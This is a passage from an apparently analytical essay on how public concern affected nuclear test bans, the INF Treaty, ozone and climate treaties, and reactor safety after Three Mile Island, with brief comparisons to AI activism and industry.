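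On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium. It conducted about 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including the largest man-made explosion in history. President Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks and atmospheric testing the following spring. Soviet citizens had no free press or elections through which to object. American campaigners could press only their own government to stop, and once the Soviet Union had resumed testing, most Americans no longer wanted the United States to stop.

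### How underground testing made a treaty possible

In October 1962 the Soviet Union's missiles in Cuba brought it and the United States close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both came out of the crisis keener on a deal. Cousins was about to visit Moscow on an errand for the Pope, and Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the United States wanted a test ban. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev that December and over six hours the next April, when Khrushchev was angry about what he saw as a broken American promise on inspections. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a bold speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June 1963. Within seven weeks negotiators in Moscow had agreed on a treaty.

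The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban in 1963 by leaving out underground tests. Each country could detect a large explosion in the air from outside the other's borders, mainly by sampling the wind for radioactive debris. A ban on such tests needed no inspectors, and the two sides no longer had to settle their argument over how to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

The exemption for underground tests also suited people who wanted better weapons. The United States had shown in 1957 that it could test underground, and the Soviets had tried it by 1962. The American military chiefs could have blocked the treaty in the Senate by testifying against it. They backed it in return for promises that included more underground testing and keeping the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere.

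The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. Cousins had organised a national committee to campaign for it, and support in polls ranged from 60 to more than 80 per cent. A survey of senators in May had found that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short.

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, treats public concern as a main cause of both the moratorium and the treaty. He has good evidence for the role Cousins played. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own initiative. But Cousins was a well-connected editor, as Wittner acknowledges, and his access to two heads of government is weak evidence of what ordinary SANE members achieved.

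The argument that the missile crisis led to the test ban rests mostly on timing. Khrushchev rejected American proposals for a ban limited to above-ground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, then accepted one in the summer of 1963. American opinion can't explain the change, because support for a two-sided ban had been steady since the mid-1950s and Graham found little sign that the crisis had altered it. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the chief American negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for China and other countries to get the bomb. He had supported one since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

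The movement helps explain why governments were considering a test ban at all in 1963. Years of protest, much of it abroad, meant that testing damaged the reputation of any country that did it. An agreement to stop was therefore one of the few gestures that could impress the whole world without either side giving up any weapons.

Kennedy seems to have underestimated his public support. According to Graham, neither his staff nor his pollster knew that most people favoured a two-sided treaty until after he had settled for a partial one. He realised it partly from crowds' reactions to his speeches, and several advisers thought he then regretted not having sought a complete ban. Officials had also misjudged the public in 1957, when they overestimated alarm about Sputnik. Still, a complete ban would have required Khrushchev to accept more inspectors, which American public opinion could not have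 made him do.

### More tests, out of sight

The treaty is a clear case of displacement. Official counts, which leave out joint American and British tests, show how completely testing moved:

| Country | Above ground or under water, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Above ground or under water, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
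| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

The two countries conducted 568 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards. Boyer points out that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but the moratorium covered more than half of the earlier period. A comparison that leaves those years out is fairer. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. No later year came near the 96 tests of 1962, so the treaty may have ended a burst of testing. It did not slow weapons development, and some underground explosions were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

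The treaty did work as a public health measure. Fallout declined, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Underground tests released far less radioactive material than atmospheric tests, although some leaked gas and particles, and a few of these leaks crossed borders (National Security Archive, 2013). The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

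It also badly weakened the movement. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965, and magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. SANE survived.

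In Downs's account, the public loses interest when it discovers what a solution will cost. Here people lost interest because fallout was no longer getting into their milk. Boyer lists other reasons, including better relations with Moscow, enthusiasm for nuclear power and the Vietnam War, which became the focus of many activists. But campaigners had used fallout to get people to listen to the case for disarmament, so once governments had dealt with the fallout, they faced much less pressure to disarm.

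### The nuclear freeze

Fear of nuclear war returned at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union was aiming new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and in December 1979 NATO decided to respond by basing American missiles there, some of which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the same month. President Reagan took office in 1981 with plans for a large military build-up, and some of his officials talked as if the United States could survive a nuclear war. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and other European capitals.

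The American campaign grew out of a short document that Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks that each side was complying. The proposal was easy to explain, and it avoided Stevenson's mistake by binding both countries. Polls regularly found that at least 70 per cent of Americans supported a freeze.

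On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York's Central Park, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn ten states held non-binding votes on a nuclear freeze, and nine approved it. In the House of Representatives a freeze resolution lost by two votes in August 1982, then passed by 278 to 149 in May 1983 with amendments that weakened it. Later that month the House approved funding for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads, and in the autumn the Senate blocked the resolution. Members of Congress could please their voters with a symbolic vote and still fund the weapons. In 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

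These results count against a rule that Graham drew from the earlier decades. He thought that presidents could ignore a majority of 50 to 59 per cent, at least for a while, but that support above 70 per cent "causes" the political system to act. The freeze had more than 70 per cent support and never became policy. The debate over a test ban is more consistent with his claim about smaller majorities. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985, and a Gallup poll the following April found that 56 per cent of Americans wanted their country to stop too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Most Back Atom Test Ban*. Reagan refused, and the Soviets resumed testing in early 1987.

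### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and the lingering deaths of the survivors. Supporters of the freeze hoped the film would win people over to their cause, and conservatives feared it would. The government took it seriously enough to put George Shultz, the secretary of state, on air straight afterwards.

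Researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast. They generally found that viewers thought and worried more about nuclear war but had hardly changed their minds about arms policy. Most Americans already supported a freeze, so there were few people left for the film to persuade. Weeks of publicity had also reached people who never watched it, so comparing viewers with non-viewers could miss some of its effect. The studies suggest that a vivid film can make people pay more attention to an issue for a time without changing their views on it.

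The film may have had more influence on Reagan, who saw it in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything possible to prevent a nuclear war and that it needed a strong deterrent. In January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, but by then he had also learned that a NATO exercise in November might have made Soviet leaders fear a real attack, and he was about to run for re-election.

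### Who brought about the treaty of 1987

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because Gorbachev accepted the inspectors Khrushchev had refused, each country could watch the other destroy its missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. This time the two sides gave up weapons, although they kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles, submarines and aircraft.

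Reagan had first proposed scrapping these missiles in November 1981, soon after the first huge marches in Europe. Some of his advisers liked the idea because it would answer the protesters and because they expected the Soviets to reject it, which they did. The movement failed in its most urgent aim, which was to keep the American missiles out of Europe. They began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks.

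Wittner sees the movement as a main cause of Reagan's change of course. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, he argued that each wave of anti-nuclear activism since 1945 had led directly to changes in policy, partly by narrowing leaders' options. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued more narrowly that protest can push American presidents into arms talks by making them worry about elections and by strengthening their critics in Congress. The timing fits this argument, since Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, at the height of the freeze campaign. Knopf's argument doesn't explain why some talks succeed and others fail.

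Harrison (2023) reaches a similar view in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a survey of past protests written with campaigns against AI in mind. He describes Reagan as moving from the charge that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters to telling them "I'm with you". In fact Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and made his best-known charges of manipulation that October, so his words alone do not show a conversion. Harrison also quotes a 1983 remark in which Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he himself should go to Moscow and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The condition about arms control suggests a politician responding to pressure, but the proposal goes well beyond what the freeze campaign had asked for.

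Other evidence suggests that Reagan had strong views of his own. He had long disliked the idea that only the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. By then the mass protests had subsided and he could not run for president again, so fear of losing votes is a poor explanation for his position.

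The case for crediting Gorbachev is stronger still. Reagan was president from 1981, and the movement was at its largest in 1982 and 1983, yet the two countries reached no agreement on nuclear weapons in those years. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Early in 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depended on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences, and the treaty followed within ten months. The Soviet economy was struggling, and he wanted to spend less on arms. But he had also met Western doctors and scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he said he had absorbed some of their ideas. If so, the movement may have had some influence on Soviet policy, even though it had no electoral power there.

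Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the treaties that followed by only 5 to 15. These numbers are rough, since he spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in protests against AI. The gap between the two estimates is still plausible, because a movement can give its own government reasons to negotiate but has far less influence over whether the rival government accepts.

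## Ozone and climate: two global risks with different outcomes

Like radioactive fallout, ozone loss and global warming are invisible dangers that scientists first reported. Both also call for cooperation, because gases released in one country spread through the whole atmosphere. Yet governments have almost ended the production of the chemicals that destroy ozone, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from about 22 billion tonnes in 1988 to about 38 billion in 2025. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes the difference mainly to what each treaty would have cost the United States. For ozone, at least, public opinion did more than that argument suggests, since American shoppers turned against the chemicals about a decade before government economists settled the case for a treaty.

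### The turn against spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used mainly in spray cans but also in refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs were popular because they were stable, and so neither flammable nor toxic. That stability also lets them drift up intact to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would break apart there and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone in a chain of reactions that leaves it free to react again, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a lot of ozone. In 1971 researchers had estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

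Nobody had yet measured such a loss. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative", and the industry campaigned to discredit it. Even so, Sunstein reports, Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use at the time. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The following year the EPA banned CFCs from all but essential sprays, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

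Skin cancer is easy to picture, and few people minded switching from spray cans to roll-on deodorant. Demand for spray cans fell right after heavy press coverage, which makes worry about ozone the likelier cause, though sales figures cannot separate worried shoppers from those who just preferred another product.

The ban did not cover other uses, so makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics kept buying CFCs, and public interest faded once the sprays were gone. Little happened in the first years of the Reagan administration, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said that, given what they now knew, they would not have banned the sprays. Pressure for disarmament had fallen similarly after the 1963 treaty dealt with fallout. With ozone, however, the 1977 act remained in force after public concern faded. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental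 group, sued the EPA to make it use its powers under the act, and the settlement committed the agency to a timetable for deciding on further controls.

Europeans had the same science as Americans but did much less. The public in most European countries was fairly indifferent, and governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. As American emissions fell, Europe became the main source of CFC emissions.

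### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the area of thin ozone was as big as the United States. People called it a hole, which helped the public picture the problem. When serious negotiations began in December 1986, scientists had still not proved that CFCs caused the hole.

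DuPont changed its position that year and backed an international freeze on CFC emissions, while still denying any immediate danger. Sunstein calls the reasons for the industry's shift unclear but suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had a reputation to protect. It had also made progress on substitutes, which would sell better if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join a treaty, because otherwise its rivals could move production to countries that hadn't joined.

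Work on CFC substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. American producers began looking for them in the 1970s under public pressure, and DuPont cut back its work in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. Even after the treaty, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators in early March 1988 to stop making CFCs. Later that month a panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase them out. Scientific evidence seems to have influenced that decision more than public mood did, although the company also knew by then that the treaty would shrink its market.

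Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted strong controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, while the White House budget office resisted them. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge the president to seek the virtual elimination of these chemicals. The argument inside the administration ended after the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost.

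The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The CFC target was a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the Americans had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred. Developing countries got ten extra years and, later, an initial $400 million to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

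Governments then tightened the treaty quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. By the London meeting, the European Community was pressing for a firm timetable, and ICI had seen that it could make money from substitutes.

Some of those substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries are phasing them down too, under the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), 164 parties have ratified the amendment, and it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

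### The ozone layer's recovery

Countries have taken 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances off the market, according to WMO figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). But in 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions soon fell. Air samples had revealed the cheating, much as they could reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere.

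The ozone layer recovers slowly because some CFCs last for a century or more. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

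Any single year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the mass of missing ozone over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990 to 2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, which NOAA (2026) attributed to the weather. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The same article puts recovery in the 2070s, a little later than the 2022 assessment did.

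### Climate alarm and the Kyoto Protocol

Scientists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, but many Americans first heard about it in the hot, dry summer of 1988. On 23 June James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent sure that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation, and newspapers put the story on their front pages. That August George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

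The alarm did lead to research funding. Congress set up a federal global change research programme in 1990, and its budget soon passed $1 billion a year. Cutting emissions was much harder. The UN climate convention of 1992 contained no numerical limits, largely because the United States refused to accept any. Sunstein describes American policy up to 2007 as "wait and learn", which meant research and voluntary action instead of compulsory cuts. A government can therefore fund research as a cheap way to show concern while it puts off a more expensive decision.

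In July 1997, five months before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. The Montreal Protocol would not have met the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years. At Kyoto, industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level over the period 2008 to 2012, with a target of 7 per cent for the United States. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

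All 36 countries that took part fully in the first period complied, some by buying permits from others. In 2007 Sunstein had expected most members of the European Union to miss their targets, because ten of the 15 he listed had been well off course in 2003. The financial crisis of 2008 helped countries comply by reducing output, as did the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after communism, which had cut emissions there before the treaty existed. Meanwhile, emissions grew quickly in China and other countries without targets.

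### The school strikes and what followed

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, began skipping school to protest outside parliament. Pupils in other countries copied her, and in September 2019 organisers counted several million people in one week of marches, far more than have ever marched about AI. Britain passed a law in June 2019 to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and the European Union made the same goal binding in 2021.

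The strikers' share of the credit is hard to judge. The British government asked its official advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, after a UN scientific report and before the strikes spread widely. The strikes probably made the advice easier to accept, but they did not start the process. The pandemic ended the mass marches in early 2020.

The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, rewarded people and companies for using clean energy and imposed little direct cost on voters. Its sponsors named it after a more popular cause, as the sponsors of the education act of 1958 had done. No Republican voted for it, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early. A law passed while public concern is high may not last, especially if one party has opposed it from the start.

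Spending on clean-energy research has not closely followed concern about the climate either. Rich countries spent heavily on energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, then let that spending decline for much of the next two decades while warnings about the climate grew stronger. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, 20 countries promised to double their spending on clean-energy research within five years, but although their spending rose, it did not double in that time.

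### Worried, but unwilling to pay much

Polls help explain why the alarm led to so little action. In 2006, according to polls Sunstein cites, Americans ranked the environment twelfth among the country's most important problems, below petrol and heating oil prices. Among environmental problems, they ranked climate change ninth, well below damage to the ozone layer, which governments had been repairing for almost two decades. Strong majorities opposed raising taxes on petrol and electricity to reduce warming.

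More Americans worry about the climate now, but in a Pew Research Center survey in early 2024 it still came near the bottom of a list of 20 priorities for the president and Congress. Willingness to pay also falls quickly as the price rises. In a poll in late 2018, a little over half of Americans said they would accept an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills to fight climate change, and only about a quarter would accept $40.

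Sunstein thought it might take a vivid incident, "a kind of September 11 for climate change", to alter these attitudes. Many deadly heatwaves, fires and floods have followed, but each struck only some places, and scientists can usually say only that warming made it more likely or more severe. The ozone hole, by contrast, had a single cause, and satellite images showed it growing from year to year.

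### A survey of 125 countries

The best-known survey of support for climate action gives a more hopeful picture. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people, by telephone or in person, in 125 countries that together hold 92 per cent of the world's population. The sample in most countries was about 1,000. Interviewers used questions designed by Andre and colleagues (2024) to ask people whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country would do the same.

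In the survey, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent and another 6 per cent said they would give less, according to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, an interview with the researchers. The share willing to give the full 1 per cent ranged from 30 to 93 per cent across countries, and was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62 per cent) than in the poorest fifth (78 per cent). Most people (89 per cent) wanted their governments to do more.

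On average, however, people thought that only 43 per cent of others in their country would give 1 per cent. Our World in Data points out that the average guess was too low in every country surveyed. This looks like pluralistic ignorance on a global scale. It matters because people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to. For each extra percentage point in someone's guess about others, their own chance of saying yes was 0.46 points higher. The researchers concluded that telling people how much support exists could have a large effect. The correlation can't establish that, because people who care about the climate may simply assume that others do too.

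The gap between 69 and 43 per cent may also exaggerate the mistake, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. In an American test, people who said yes went on to give 43 per cent more to a climate charity than people who said no, so the answer partly predicts giving, but a single donation is a much smaller commitment than 1 per cent of income every month. Respondents may have been guessing what their neighbours would really pay, in which case some of their pessimism was realistic. The question also didn't specify who would collect the money or how, and carbon taxes often lose support over those details.

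Even with those doubts, a misjudgement in the same direction in all 125 countries is striking, and politicians may share it. But correcting it would do little to make voters give the issue higher priority, because someone can learn that most neighbours agree and still vote based on the price of petrol.

### National costs or public mood

According to Sunstein, the United States joined the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it paid, and stayed out of Kyoto because it expected the opposite. The table shows the American costs and benefits he used, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto). The Montreal estimates are the EPA's, and the Kyoto estimates are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

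| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries taking part | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts by the United States alone | about 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from Montreal's cuts even if no other country had made them. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would have lowered the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03 °C, partly because it set no limits for China or India. They also expected warming to do less damage in the United States than in most other places.

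National interest explains some facts that party politics cannot. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously under Reagan, who was not an environmentalist, but the United States did not ratify Kyoto under Clinton, even though his vice-president, Al Gore, had helped to negotiate it. European governments were cautious about ozone controls but keen on Kyoto, which set easy targets for some of Europe's largest countries. Germany's emissions, for example, had already fallen by 10 per cent between 1990 and 1997, mainly because reunification closed much of East German industry.

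The figures in the table are less comparable than they look. Economists usually give future harm less weight the further off it is, and the discount rate sets how fast that weight falls. The EPA used a low rate and counted deaths from skin cancer as far ahead as 2165. Sunstein accepts that a low rate would also greatly increase the estimated benefits of limiting climate change. The contrast between the treaties therefore depends partly on a moral choice about how much future people should count. Nordhaus and Boyer also published their book in 2000, three years after the Senate's 95 to 0 vote. Senators had at most a rough sense of the costs, based partly on industry studies that Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

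Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer who replied to Sunstein, argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He also objected that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss, which is more useful for explaining the outcome. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs and could sell the replacements, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels and a coal company can't easily switch to making solar panels. A cheaper treaty might not have solved the problem either. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agreed with Sunstein that a worldwide carbon tax or trading scheme would lower the cost of cutting emissions, but doubted that it would much change which countries benefit.

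The timing of the aerosol boycott makes it the best test of Sunstein's argument. Americans gave up spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the EPA banned CFCs from them in 1978. Reagan's economists did not report until almost a decade later, so their analysis cannot explain either event. Sunstein concedes that public opinion "matters greatly" when people act on it, and that the boycott softened industry's opposition by making controls cheaper. By 1987 American companies had already lost most of their aerosol business and done some of the work on substitutes. Part of the low cost in the table therefore resulted from public concern.

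Americans still boycotted only what was easy to give up. They stopped buying aerosol sprays but kept their refrigerators and air conditioners. Public concern also gave companies a reason to look for ways to remove CFCs from cooling, but doing so took new chemicals and a treaty.

European experience is harder to interpret. In the 1970s the public was indifferent and governments did little, which fits the view that public mood matters. In the late 1980s opinion changed sharply in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and governments changed course too. But at about the same time the chemical company ICI saw that it could profit from CFC substitutes, so either cause could explain the change in policy.

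Public pressure has also made climate action cheaper, though much more slowly. In 2000 a German government that included the Green Party guaranteed high prices for solar power. This created a market large enough for manufacturers, later mostly Chinese, to cut costs through mass production. Electricity from new solar plants is now about 90 per cent cheaper than in 2010. But cheap solar power arrived more than 20 years after Hansen's testimony, and clean replacements for jet fuel and cement are still expensive.

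## Reactor accidents and nuclear safety: Three Mile Island and Fukushima

A reactor accident happens within hours and at a known place, unlike ozone loss and global warming, which build up over decades. The nuclear industry also already has owners, engineers and a regulator who can respond. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, and the reactors eventually ran better. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors and Japan stopped all of its own. Later studies suggest that the pollution, high electricity prices and power-saving that followed killed more people than the radiation did.

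### A stuck valve in Pennsylvania

The accident at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, began at 4 am on 28 March 1979 with a fairly minor fault in the cooling system of the station's almost new second reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. Because of another misleading reading, they also believed the system held too much water, so they turned down the emergency pumps, and about half of the core melted.

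People nearby heard conflicting statements from the company and the authorities. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, feared for a time that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would explode. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, points out that the bubble could not have exploded because the system contained too little oxygen. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. The radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

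In 1976, Gallup asked Americans whether the country should cut back nuclear operations until it could put stricter rules into practice, and 40 per cent said yes. In April 1979, 66 per cent said yes. Most people therefore wanted safer reactors, which the industry could supply, and they were not asked to choose between keeping nuclear power and abolishing it.

### The Kemeny Commission and the regulator

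President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported that October. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, faulty equipment started the accident, but poorly trained operators turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. Physics Today headlined its article on the findings *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

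The commission's findings changed what safety researchers worked on. Early regulators had based their planning on the largest cooling pipe breaking in half during a power cut, according to a *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of reactor safety. They expected a plant that could survive this to survive smaller failures too, and paid much less attention to the risk of confused operators mishandling a small leak. After 1979 the NRC put more of its research money into small leaks, control-room design and the behaviour of melted fuel. It also made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of many possible chains of failure. A 1975 government study using this method had concluded that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than a large broken pipe, but it had little influence on the rules until the 1979 accident confirmed its findings.

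The extra research money did not last. The NRC's research budget was already growing before the Three Mile Island accident, passed $200 million a year in the early 1980s, and had fallen by roughly half by the end of the decade. It fell partly because some very expensive experiments ended. The United States had also stopped ordering reactors, so it had less use for research on new ones.

Changes to the rules lasted longer. The NRC held back new operating licences for most of a year, and in May 1980 it issued an action plan that covered nearly every part of running a plant. Companies had to train operators on simulators, redesign confusing control panels, put an engineer on each shift to advise the crew, and draw up evacuation plans with local officials. The NRC placed at least two of its own inspectors at each plant. It also set up an operations centre staffed around the clock and required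 plants to report serious events at once, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. The accident also led France to improve its control rooms and emergency drills, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency began sending inspection teams to countries that invited them.

The commission recommended that the industry set its own "standards of excellence". It did not recommend a moratorium on new plants, which relieved the industry.

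### How the industry came to inspect itself

Within nine months of the accident, power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a summary by the industry's lobby group, NEI. INPO is a private organisation, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years it sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team combines INPO staff with managers and engineers on loan from competing plants, who know where a crew is likely to take shortcuts. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

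INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry. At a yearly meeting of chief executives, its president presents every plant's rating, so the head of a badly run company learns the result in front of his peers. The companies' joint insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO also accredits training programmes, a job the Kemeny Commission had wanted government-approved institutions to do.

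Companies do not usually welcome inspections by their competitors. Nuclear companies accepted them because the accident at Three Mile Island had caused the industry "a crisis of confidence that threatened its very existence", in the words of the publisher's description of *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. As the book's title suggests, a meltdown at the worst plant would damage the owners of the best ones. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the plant's undamaged first reactor stayed closed until 1985.

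Rees considers INPO a success and calls its method "communitarian regulation", in which firms hold one another to a shared standard. But Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that peer pressure was much more effective once the regulator had stepped in. INPO criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

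American power companies also had little to lose by sharing their mistakes with each other, because most had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers. Like the power companies, frontier AI companies can all be damaged by a single incident, such as the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. But they compete for the same customers and staff, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know.

### Whether American reactors became safer

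A typical American reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times in 1980 and between one and two times in 1990. Each unplanned shutdown puts strain on the equipment and gives operators a chance to make a mistake. Reactors also produced more of the electricity they were capable of producing, as the national averages show:

| Year | Output as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|
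| 1980 | 56% |
| 1987 | 57% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 2000 | 88% |

Average output hardly changed for seven years after 1980, so any effect the accident had on everyday performance was slow. Output later rose partly because operators gained experience and because several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which rewarded plants that ran without interruption. INPO and the NRC pressed for improvements at the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. The figures measure reliability, which is only a rough guide to the chance of a meltdown. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, but a single accident is a poor baseline for judging how much the risk has fallen.

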